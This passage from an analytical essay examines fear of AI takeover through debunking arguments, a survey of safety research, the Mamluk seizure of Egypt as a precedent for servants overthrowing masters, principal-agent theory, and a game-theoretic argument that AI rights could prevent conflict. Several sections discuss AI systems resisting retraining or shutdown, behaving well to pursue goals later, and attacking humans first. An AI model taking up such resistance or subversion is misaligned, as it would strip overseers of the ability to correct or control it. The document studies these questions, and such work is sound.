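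In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) try to explain why the fear has spread to people who own no technology companies. They take the theory that the fear is marketing more seriously than Chiang does. A product that might destroy humanity sounds powerful, and talk of extinction makes it easier to brush aside present harms such as surveillance and lost jobs. But they think this doesn't explain why the stories appeal to people with nothing to sell.

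Blix and Glimmer argue that people already live with capital, which behaves as if it had a will. Executives who stop pursuing profit lose their jobs to others who will pursue it, so the pursuit continues whatever any one of them wants. People find it hard to think of a will that belongs to nobody, and hard to read a chatbot's fluent text without imagining an author. Blix and Glimmer suspect that these two difficulties together lead people to imagine a machine mind with a limitless appetite. They read the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips as a story about production for profit that moves the blame from the economic system to the tool.

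On this account, what people fear depends on their class. An executive may experience the drive for profit as a personal ambition, whereas a dockworker experiences it as a threat. This covers more people than Chiang's theory does, but it is no longer a theory of projection by rulers, because a dockworker who expects an employer to use machines against the workforce is not projecting a vice of their own. The competitive pressure that Blix and Glimmer describe is also real. Much the same pressure leads companies to hand over control in Critch and Russell's story of the production web, so Blix and Glimmer's theory also gives a reason to expect trouble from AI.

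### What safety researchers write about

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) applied the argument to published research instead of stories. They drew on Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. From this they predicted that AI safety research would count threats to him as catastrophes and treat harm to Black people as mere "bias". They also stated which results would contradict this prediction.

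They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. One language model sorted the papers by main topic, and a second coded the likely safety and ethics papers in detail, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. They classed work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control as safety, and work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

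| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them in passing, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is the most striking result and the one that depends most on the definitions. Silva and Oduro classified a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this rule itself produces part of the separation between safety and ethics papers. They also coded only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any mention of race that appeared only in the body of a paper.

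This problem affects their other evidence less. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in safety terms, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Some of these papers show that toxic-language filters harm people who speak African American English. The researchers presented this harm as a matter of ethics, even though the filters are safety measures. One can reasonably conclude that the safety field, at least at these conferences, pays very little attention to racial harm.

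Silva and Oduro also conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their data can't show this, because they did not code how severe or how likely each harm was. They quote Hinton saying that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. That ranking may reflect the number of lives at stake if he is right about the risk, but if he is wrong, it diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming. Counting papers cannot settle whether he is right, just as a flood agency's neglect of poor districts would not show that its river forecast was wrong.

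Most of the safety papers dealt with interpreting models, testing them with hostile prompts or training them to behave. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This fits poorly with the idea that safety research expresses a ruling group's fear of revolt, though the sample leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, so it may miss much of the work on loss of control.

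### Who is afraid

If the fear were a dominant group's projection, it should be most common in that group. Opinion polls could therefore test Cave's suggestion that people outside the elite might worry less. He cites no survey to support it and relies on Crawford's remark about the loudest voices. But affluent white men are often the loudest voices on a subject because journalists and conference organisers give them a platform, so finding out who is afraid requires asking people who lack one.

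The wording of the poll would matter a lot. Blix and Glimmer describe Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, and dockworkers who struck against automation the following year. All of them might tell a pollster that AI worries them, but worrying about wages is different from worrying about extinction. A fair test would ask specifically about loss of control or human extinction and compare the answers by race, sex, income and country. It would also have to account for how much people had heard about the subject, since a group that seldom hears about a danger will report little fear of it.

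If poorer people, women and people of colour were at least as worried as affluent white men, Cave's prediction would fail. His defenders might reply that these groups are afraid because they expect the powerful to use AI against them. They may well be right, but if the theory attributes the fear to dominating others in some people and to being dominated in everyone else, no pattern of answers could count against it.

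Mudede gives a few examples of the fear outside the elite. In 1984 the Brooklyn group Newcleus released a song about household machines that turn on their owners. In 1983 the Detroit duo Cybotron had welcomed the end of humanity in "Clear", a vision that Mudede says was terrifying for many people, "even in Black America". Two songs can't establish how common these reactions were, but they show that people outside the ruling group can imagine a machine takeover with dread or pleasure.

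Mudede also quotes the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who wonders whether the real threat is to the public or whether "those with power now fear becoming marginalized". The answer depends on what AI would do. Many others might welcome a machine that only removed the powerful from their positions, but even people with no privileges to lose would have reason to fear one that caused human extinction.

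### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false merely because it has a disreputable origin. A debunking argument avoids the fallacy if it concludes only that people's holding the belief is no evidence for it.

Probability makes the difference clear. Let D mean that the danger is real and F mean that a certain group is afraid. Then

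odds of D after learning F = odds of D before × P(F given D) / P(F given not D)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the danger is real, a probability of 10%. If the group had an 80% chance of being afraid whether or not the danger was real, the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the chance was 80% with a real danger and 40% without one, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Projection can therefore weaken the evidence without eliminating it. Even if a debunker shows that the group's fear is no evidence at all, the probability stays at 10%, where it started.

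Critics of the fear have one good piece of evidence that the fraction is close to 1, at least for the popular image of a machine uprising. In 1921, Čapek's audience watched robots exterminate humanity on stage, when no machine could have done so. The image therefore arose without a real danger. This gives people reason to question their fear if it rests on such stories or on the fact that many eminent people share it.

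The evidence has less force against a worked-out argument. Wiener's worry that a machine could follow its scoring rules to a disastrous result and Hinton's claim that an AI may form dangerous subgoals both rest on premises that people can check. Even if both men were projecting, that would not weaken their arguments.

If a suspicious origin is enough to dismiss the fear of AI, it is also enough to dismiss reassurance about AI. Companies that sell AI profit from public confidence in it, and people used to obedient staff may too easily expect machines to obey.

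A projected fear could also be accurate. Chiang was being satirical when he wrote that start-up culture could serve as a "blueprint for civilization-destroying AIs", but technology companies do build the most advanced AI and decide what to train it to do. Slaveholders who expected the people they enslaved to behave as they themselves did were guessing about human beings they had not designed. A company that trained a system to win at any cost would have much better grounds for expecting it to be ruthless. Chiang could accept this and say that it proves his point, since the remedy he proposed was for companies to change how they behave. He would then agree with those who fear AI that there is something to fear, and disagree about whom to restrain first.

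## The view that servants who seized power are a precedent for AI

Some rulers have lost power to the people who served them. Writers who defend the fear of AI look for cases in which the servants were strong, carefully trained and apparently loyal. The fullest example is Egypt in 1250, when the late sultan's slave-soldiers killed his heir. The state that they and their successors built lasted until 1517. A slave-soldier is someone whom a ruler buys or takes as a slave and trains to fight in an armed force. Unlike rebels on a plantation, these men had been given weapons, commands and usually their freedom by their master.

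### How a sultan trained his soldiers

Muslim rulers began to build armies of slaves in the ninth century. The Arabic word for such a soldier, mamluk, means "owned". *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390* (Northrup, 2008) describes the institution as prominent in nearly all Islamic societies for a thousand years. Rulers liked these soldiers because a boy from far away had no tribe or relatives nearby to side with. Traders supplied Egypt mostly with Kipchak Turks from the Eurasian steppe. The owner converted the boys to Islam and had them spend years learning to ride and fight. He then usually freed them, and he appointed the ablest as amirs, or commanders, who lived on revenue from land he assigned them.

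The main safeguard was a young soldier's dependence on one man for his food, rank and prospects. Other rules were meant to stop the soldiers from founding powerful families. A mamluk's son was born a free Muslim, and since Islamic law forbids enslaving free Muslims, he could not enter the corps as his father had. A soldier's land was supposed to return to the ruler when he died. Levanoni adds in *Shajar al-Durr* that rulers customarily mixed soldiers of several peoples to keep the army balanced and loyal.

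Al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin, abandoned the custom of mixing troops. Before he became sultan of Egypt in 1240, his army deserted him in Syria and a cousin imprisoned him. After that, he trusted only his own mamluks, bought Turks in great numbers and gave them high commands. One of his regiments was the Bahriyya.

### The killing of Turanshah

Al-Salih died in November 1249, while French crusaders under Louis IX were invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been his slave, hid his death with the help of the eunuch in charge of his mamluks. They sent to Anatolia for Turanshah, al-Salih's son by another woman. A new sultan normally brought in his own soldiers and advisers, which threatened everyone who had served the old one. Levanoni thinks Shajar al-Durr and the mamluks backed Turanshah because they expected him to depend on them.

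Turanshah arrived in February 1250 and tried to promote his own men, as his father had done. But he controlled neither the army nor the treasury. When drunk, he would slice the tips off candles with his sword, calling out the name of one of his father's commanders at each stroke. In early May the mamluks attacked him at a feast. Johnston's *The Mamluk Revolution in Egypt, 1250* repeats the crusader Jean de Joinville's account, in which Turanshah fled to a tower and the mamluks set it on fire.

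According to Levanoni, the killers believed that preserving al-Salih's system of government justified the murder. They did not think they had betrayed their training. They made al-Salih's widow sultan, and she continued to sign as the mother of his dead son. When the caliph in Baghdad objected to a woman ruler and the dynasty's Syrian branch took Damascus, they replaced her with Aybak, a middle-ranking commander whom she married. They also made a child of the old dynasty nominal sultan until they had defeated his relatives.

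This part of the story fits AI fairly well. The soldiers had been loyal to al-Salih and to the arrangements that gave them their positions, but their loyalty did not pass to his son. A developer could likewise successfully give an AI system certain goals and then find that it resists attempts to change them. The killing also resembles what instrumental convergence predicts, because men with different private ambitions all had a reason to stop Turanshah from removing them.

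Once in power, Mamluk commanders bought and trained the next generation of soldiers themselves. Each new sultan tended to promote his own men over his predecessor's. Forty-seven sultans ruled in 267 years, an average of less than six years each. Those who use the parallel compare the commanders' control of recruitment to AI systems training their own successors without human involvement.

### What historians dispute

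Retellings for readers interested in AI tend to describe years of perfect obedience and then a single coordinated strike. In *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (2023), the historian Yaacov Lev doubts much of this and asks how a small corps that "lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed" came to seem so important.

It is doubtful that al-Salih's mamluks were obedient even before they seized power. Levanoni writes that they stayed with him when the rest of his army deserted, which would explain why he trusted them. But Lev, citing a chronicler who says most of the mamluks left too, finds it puzzling that al-Salih kept buying more. In retellings, al-Salih also bought a thousand boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. The chroniclers date a purchase of 400 to 1,000 mamluks to about 1230, when he was still heir to the throne, and Lev thinks it very unlikely that these were the men al-Salih later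 promoted. The two chroniclers who lived at the time do not connect the regiment with the island.

The Bahriyya's fame as the force that saved Egypt from the crusaders rests on the account of one of those two, Ibn Wasil. He was well informed, and Lev once accepted his version. Lev now suspects that Ibn Wasil shaped it to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs.

The safeguards were also less strict than they sound. A later chronicler states that under al-Salih a dead mamluk's land went to his son, or to a comrade if he had no son. Sons of sultans also inherited the throne, and the descendants of the sultan Qalawun established hereditary rule for a time. Levanoni (2009), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, finds that the Mamluks were ambiguous about the rules of succession. So the Mamluks did control recruitment, but people did not always have to be former slaves to hold power.

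The soldiers also did not stay united for long. Lev describes the regiments of the 1250s as small groups of "rootless desperados". In January 1254 Aybak arranged the murder of the Bahriyya's leading commander, and most of the regiment fled to Syria. They sold their services to rival princes there and took part in two failed invasions of Egypt. Qutuz, one of Aybak's mamluks, seized the throne in 1259 and defeated the Mongols the next year. Weeks later a group led by Baybars, a member of the Bahriyya, killed Qutuz, and Baybars became sultan.

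These corrections undermine the idea of a patient conspiracy, but the danger remains. The old dynasty lost Egypt even though its soldiers spent ten years killing one another. AI systems that fought among themselves could take power from people in much the same way.

The comparison is weaker on who lost power. The Mamluks took Egypt from Turanshah's family, the Ayyubids, who were themselves a military dynasty of Kurdish origin. Most Egyptians had never shared in the Ayyubids' power. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems taking control from a company's directors or from a government. A takeover from all of humanity would be a much larger event, and Egypt in 1250 is only indirect evidence for it. Mamluk rulers also depended on taxes from farmers and merchants, so they had to keep most of their subjects alive and working, which advanced AI might not need to do.

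### Janissaries, mercenaries and conquerors

The Ottoman sultans trained slave-soldiers called Janissaries in a similar way, but the Janissaries never replaced the dynasty. Officials took boys as a levy from Christian families in the Balkans. The state converted the boys, raised them in barracks and kept them as the sultan's legal slaves. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist James Miller (2026) describes how the corps nevertheless acquired wealth and local ties in Istanbul. It mutinied over pay, killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked the modernisation of the army. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, and his family kept the throne for almost another century.

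The two cases suggest that training and isolation can make soldiers loyal for a time, but that they later develop interests of their own. What happened next depended on the ruler's strength. The Janissaries also did great harm without ever taking over. Likewise, an AI system that could veto any attempt to reform it would be a serious problem even if it never took over.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to outlast Muslim sultans by a growing margin. Blaydes and Chaney attribute much of this to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on landed nobles for soldiers and had to bargain with them, which in time made the kings' rule more stable. Sultans who imported soldiers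 needed local notables less, so the notables had less bargaining power.

The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slave-soldiers. A brother, rather than a bodyguard, might also have ended a ruler's short reign. But the proposed mechanism is interesting because it does not require soldiers to be disloyal. A government with an obedient AI army might similarly no longer have to bargain with its citizens.

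Miller wrote his essay with extensive help from AI and published it in January 2026. It pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical or natural precedents. These go far beyond soldiers and include cancer, Soviet factory quotas and insecure internet protocols. The cases about power fall into groups that support different conclusions.

| Relation to the losing side | Some of Miller's cases | What such cases can tell us about AI |
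|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and contractors it had trained, armed or paid | Mamluks, Janissaries, Rome's Praetorian Guard, Russia's Wagner Group | Whether a force turns on those it serves |
| Outsiders who attacked it | Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the Normans in England | What a stronger party can do to a weaker one |
| Outsiders it let in as allies or traders | The Manchus in China, the East India Company in India | How access and dependence become control |

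The conquest of Mexico shows that a few hundred people with better weapons, local allies and no scruples can bring down an empire. It is not evidence about whether a trained subordinate will rebel, because Cortés did not begin as a servant of the Aztecs. The Praetorian Guard shows that bodyguards can murder an emperor and auction his throne, but the guards were no cleverer than other Romans. The feared AI would be both a subordinate and far more capable than humans. None of Miller's cases has both features to anything like that degree, and adding more cases of each kind would not supply one that does.

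Only two of the ten hired forces in the essay's chapter on hired power, the Mamluks and the Saxon mercenaries in post-Roman Britain, ended up ruling in their employer's place. Most of the others mutinied, extorted money or started a war. Microsoft, which supplied IBM with an operating system, merely took much of the profit. One case reflects well on those who disobeyed. Napoleon sent Polish troops to crush the Haitian revolution, and some of them deserted or changed sides when they saw that they were there to restore slavery. A person who wants AI to refuse monstrous orders wants it to be capable of similar disobedience.

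Miller chose his cases because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often servants turn on their masters. He agreed in reply to a reader that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Turanshah's grandfather and father both defended themselves successfully. In 1227 his grandfather, al-Kamil, suspected that a regiment of mamluks he had inherited would side with his brother. Lev records that al-Kamil arrested two leading conspirators and ten commanders and seized their property. Turanshah's father, al-Salih, later broke up another regiment, although it had helped to put him on the throne, and gave its land to his own men. Both rulers had enough loyal troops to carry out their purges. Turanshah was attempting the same kind of purge, but he announced his intentions before he had any loyal troops.

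For AI, this suggests that people should keep the means of replacing a system outside that system's control and ready in advance. It also means that the precedent applies only under certain conditions. Rulers used slave-soldiers for a thousand years, and they would hardly have continued if those soldiers had always seized power, as al-Salih's did.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a general theory of unreliable servants, which concerns the principal-agent problem. When one person (the principal) has another (the agent) do a task but can't fully observe what the agent does, the principal has difficulty getting the agent to serve the principal's interests. This problem arises between shareholders and managers as well as between sultans and soldiers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies the theory and the common law of agency to AI agents.

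A simple model shows what hidden behaviour costs. Suppose a task costs a worker effort worth e, and the employer pays a wage w. The employer catches a worker who shirks with probability q, and the worst available punishment is to withhold the wage. A worker who does the job gains w − e, and one who shirks gains (1 − q)w on average. The worker will therefore do the job only if

w − e ≥ (1 − q)w, which means w ≥ e / q

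The lowest wage that prevents shirking exceeds the worker's cost of effort, e, by e(1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that a shirker is caught. Economists call this excess an agency rent. If the effort costs the worker 10 and the employer catches every shirker, the rent is zero. If the employer catches half of them, the wage has to be 20 and the rent is 10. If the employer catches one in ten, the wage has to be 100 and the rent is 90.

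AI developers can also try to train a system to want to do the job, which no employer can do so directly. If they succeed completely, there is no conflict of interest to manage, but if they succeed only partly, what they can observe still matters. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did. It argues that AI researchers have given new names to behaviour that economists had already defined, such as "deferred subversion", in which a system behaves well now in order to pursue another goal later. The chronicles contain no evidence that al-Salih's soldiers were doing this. They seem to have turned against his son when he threatened them.

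### Whether abler agents take more

Hanson used this theory against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while people become unable to secure their real interests. In his account, some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, until people can no longer recover control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read this as a claim that improvements in AI would increase agency rents and losses so much that people would end up worse off than before. He thought it more plausible that rents and losses would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. An agent who did twice as much would cost its principal about twice as much, and the principal would still gain.

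Hanson says that the large literature on agency has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to predict modest rents. In his summary, the factors that make agency harder are hidden information, noisy results, impatience, fear of risk, irreplaceable agents, principals who can threaten extreme outcomes, and agents who coordinate easily. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do better with stupid ones.

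Several items on his list describe Egypt in 1250. The Mamluk soldiers shared a language and a patron, nobody could replace them in the middle of a war, and Turanshah was threatening to cut their heads off. Historians can explain how they took power without supposing that they were more intelligent than their masters. The case therefore suggests that armed servants are dangerous when they can act together and fear for their positions, but it is poor evidence that intelligence makes servants dangerous.

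Christiano replied that the models Hanson had in mind also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that a principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks information, which is known in the literature to cause trouble. The simple model above does not include intelligence, but an agent who is better at hiding its shirking lowers q, and the rent rises steeply. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information matter, chiefly information about the agent's effort and ability, and that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent do not show huge additional rents.

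The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people can keep checking AI systems as the systems become more capable. Catalini (2026) expects a widening gap between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify, which would support Christiano. An early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), which one of them described in a comment on Hanson's post, gave a less clear result. They tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simple online shopping task, and both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are far behind current ones, and two models can't establish a trend.

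Other critics used the example of the child king. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, a chief minister removed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Hanson replied that a few examples hardly show that smarter agents are worse on average. He is right, because advisers and generals have deposed many adult kings too. It would be more useful to compare how often child and adult kings lost their thrones, but nobody in the exchange had those figures.

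The child kings do show a limit of the economic models. A shareholder can usually sue a dishonest manager, and the manager can't abolish the court. My simple wage model would have been useless to Turanshah, who could not withhold anything from the men who held the army. Hanson said that plenty of the literature does not assume enforceable contracts, but we can learn little from firms under working legal systems about agents strong enough to remove the principal. Averages can also mislead, because a ruler can stay in power while a hundred stewards each steal a twentieth of the revenue they collect, but not after one successful coup.

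Christiano also denied that his scenario needed enormous rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use them against human interests. Al-Salih's commanders followed roughly that path, gaining land and rank through ordinary service and using them after he died. Agency models estimate how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what it will do with the proceeds.

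He added that a neighbouring king may hire cleverer advisers. The child king then has to hand over more and more decisions to his own advisers to keep up, even if he would have preferred duller ones. Al-Salih similarly relied on mamluks partly because of his wars with his relatives. Competition can thus lead principals to accept a risk that they would each refuse if they had no rivals.

Hanson ended by saying that even severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them so far in advance. That argument is much weaker now that companies widely deploy AI agents. But his demand for a model in which greater ability by itself produces disastrous losses is still fair.

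### Whether a good master is enough

Some people take comfort from Egypt's history, reasoning that if the servants' victory was good for Egypt, an AI takeover might be good for humanity. Mamluk armies stopped the Mongols in 1260 and later drove the crusaders out of the region, and Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities of its time.

Historians' judgement of the Mamluks is much less settled than this. Humphreys (2005) describes them as defenders of Egypt and lavish patrons of religion and the arts, but also as tyrannical rulers, and notes that scholars still debate whether their culture flourished or stagnated. A Christian official of the period considered Aybak able but wrote that he deliberately used terror to collect new taxes. It is also hard to know how Egypt would otherwise have been ruled. Lev sees no political break between the earlier dynasties and the Mamluks, so most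 Egyptians were probably ruled by unaccountable soldiers both before and after the Mamluks took power.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even an excellent record would not settle the matter. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers in control might keep people as pets "if we're lucky", and objects that people kept this way would still be unfree. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it is kind and never does so. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker party's interests as the weaker party judges them.

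Sparrow argues that people could be unfree even under a friendly AI that consulted them and did only what they wanted, because consultation protects freedom only if people can stop a ruler who ignores them. He says the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and those who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. Sparrow admits that it would strain republican intuitions if the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. He still thinks that people would be dominated if the AI could harm them whenever it wished, and free only if its design made such a wish impossible. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and warns that fixed goals might preserve a mistake about people's interests.

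Sparrow's argument counts against Hanson's scenario of comfortable retirees as well as against rule by benevolent sultans. If humans owned property only because powerful AI systems found it convenient to respect their ownership, their security would depend on a bargain they could not enforce. Hanson could reply that rival AI systems would check one another, which might keep people safe but would not give them a say in the decisions that affected them.

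However, the argument is about freedom, and people also value other things. Sparrow accepts that humanity might, in some circumstances, be right to agree to become AI's pet, and he says he has no firm opinion on whether superintelligence is likely. He concludes that anyone who thinks it likely should reconsider whether to build it at all. Someone facing the Mongols might reasonably have preferred a Mamluk master to a massacre. Citizens of a democracy who are not facing a massacre would give up much more than al-Salih's subjects did, because they can now remove their rulers without killing them.

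Pettit's definition applies to the soldiers too. When Turanshah cut the candles, he claimed the power to kill his father's commanders whenever he liked, though he had not yet harmed any of them.

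## The view that revolt follows from subjection, so AI should have rights

The commanders who killed Turanshah had a grievance and the weapons to act on it. Some writers think the grievance matters more. They argue that subordinates revolt because their masters oppress them, so anyone who fears a machine revolt should ask how people intend to treat the machines.

### Justified rebels

In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of *AI Narratives*, Kanta Dihal writes that people have long dreamed of a life of ease, but those who achieved one did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines have since taken over the worst of the manual labour, and AI is beginning to take over mental labour. Dihal thinks that giving a machine a mind raises moral questions that giving it muscle power does not. Human slaves were right to rebel, and intelligent machines might also be "considered justified in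 attempting to break free".

On this view, the risk of revolt depends on what the machines' owners do rather than on what the machines are like. Jefferson believed that justice and self-preservation made conflicting demands on slaveholders. If subjection causes revolt, the two demands agree, because freeing a subordinate is just and also removes the reason to rebel.

Dihal's examples are *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) recounts that the company in the film makes its replicants physically superior to humans and intends them as military, industrial and sexual slaves in space colonies. In Walton's novels, the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city with robots to do the heavy work, and Socrates talks to them and discovers that some can think. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines*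 applies the same reading to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, which learns that the crew mean to switch it off and has to face being "intelligent property".

In each story the writer has decided that the machine has a mind, so the stories can't show whether a real machine would have one. Dihal's argument also applies only if the machine has a mind, and Hanson's warning covers only AI that could resent being enslaved. Dihal's argument is also about whether a revolt would be justified, not whether one would happen. Many people with every right to rebel never do, and al-Salih's soldiers, who had much less justification for revolt than a plantation slave, killed his heir.

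*AI Apocalypse Robot Rebellion* (2024) adds an economic puzzle. Companies want a machine that can do whatever a person can, and such a machine would seem to deserve a person's moral status. But they want it largely because they would own it. If they had to give it pay and time off, they would have less reason to build it.

### Why each side attacks first

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also recommend rights for AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), but they do not assume that AI has feelings. Their argument concerns any AI that has goals partly in conflict with people's goals, can predict what others will do and plan accordingly, and has moderate power, meaning that it might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of it.

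The law now treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, if it can. The system can't achieve its goals once the company has switched it off or given it different ones, so it has a reason to resist. Police and courts would side with the company, which gives the system a reason to treat people in general as opponents. Threatening it with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects to be switched off or given different goals.

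Salib and Goldstein model this "state of nature" as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack by humans means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
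| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

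The figures are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on some debatable assumptions, chiefly that striking first gives an advantage and that each side acts as a single player. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also define an attack so broadly that a company attacks a faulty system by routinely retraining it. Ordinary maintenance and an attempt to destroy humanity therefore count as the same kind of move in the model, which is reasonable only if the system cares about keeping its present goals as much as people care about staying alive.

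### Protection without property

An obvious first reform would be to forbid the worst treatment, as animal cruelty laws do. Owners could not delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but they could still make it work all the time. Salib and Goldstein show the result by changing the humans' option from "attack" to "exploit" and the AI's option from "ignore" to "obey".

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
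|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it prefers to obey. Humans prefer exploiting it whatever it does, so the arrangement is stable. But if humans left the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000. People in this model are therefore safe only while they treat the AI badly, which resembles Jefferson's predicament, where the danger comes from letting go.

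The arrangement is also fragile. Legal protection in effect transfers some amount, t, from humans to the AI. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000. If U is the payoff from attacking a side that does not fight back, humans keep U − t, and they prefer exploitation only if this is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if

U > 4,000

A transfer of 1,500 works when U is 5,000, but Salib and Goldstein show that no transfer works when U is 3,999, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They add that the AI would have good reason to distrust the promise. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also be tempted to attack while they still had the advantage, as states arguably did in the Peloponnesian War and in 1914.

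*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes something similar as a transitional policy. Conscious AI would remain property within a five-tier hierarchy. Third-tier systems would get protections like those in animal welfare law, and fifth-tier systems would get limited civil rights, but not the right to vote or reproduce. The paper argues that this would protect the systems' welfare while keeping society in control. If Salib and Goldstein's model is right, the welfare protections alone would do little to prevent revolt.

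### How repeated trade changes the outcome

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make small bargains that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because if either side broke it, there would be nobody left to sue or no court to sue in.

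In their example, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep the bargain. Without contract law, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so neither trades. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,666 trades each side has earned 4,998, and after 1,667 it has earned 5,001. The game then looks like this:

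| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade is now each side's best choice if it expects the other to trade. If it expects an attack, though, it should still attack, so the model does not guarantee peace. Suppose one side puts the chance of an immediate attack at p, and expects a total of T from trade if no attack comes. It does better to trade only if

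T > 5,000 + 1,000 × p / (1 − p)

With T at 5,001, it has to be at least 99.9% sure that the other side will not attack. With T at 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, it can tolerate a risk of just under one half, and at 10,000 a risk of about five in six. The prospect of long-term trade therefore makes up for a good deal of mistrust. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AI is still weak, because humans would then be giving something up, and the AI would have a reason to believe that they mean to cooperate.

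The model leaves out that people and AI systems may value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that accounting for this would generally just require more trades. That holds only for very patient players. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, a player who discounts the future by more than about a fifth a year will attack, however long the trade could last. So will a patient player who sees more than a 0.06% chance at each trade that it will be the last.

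### The human evidence

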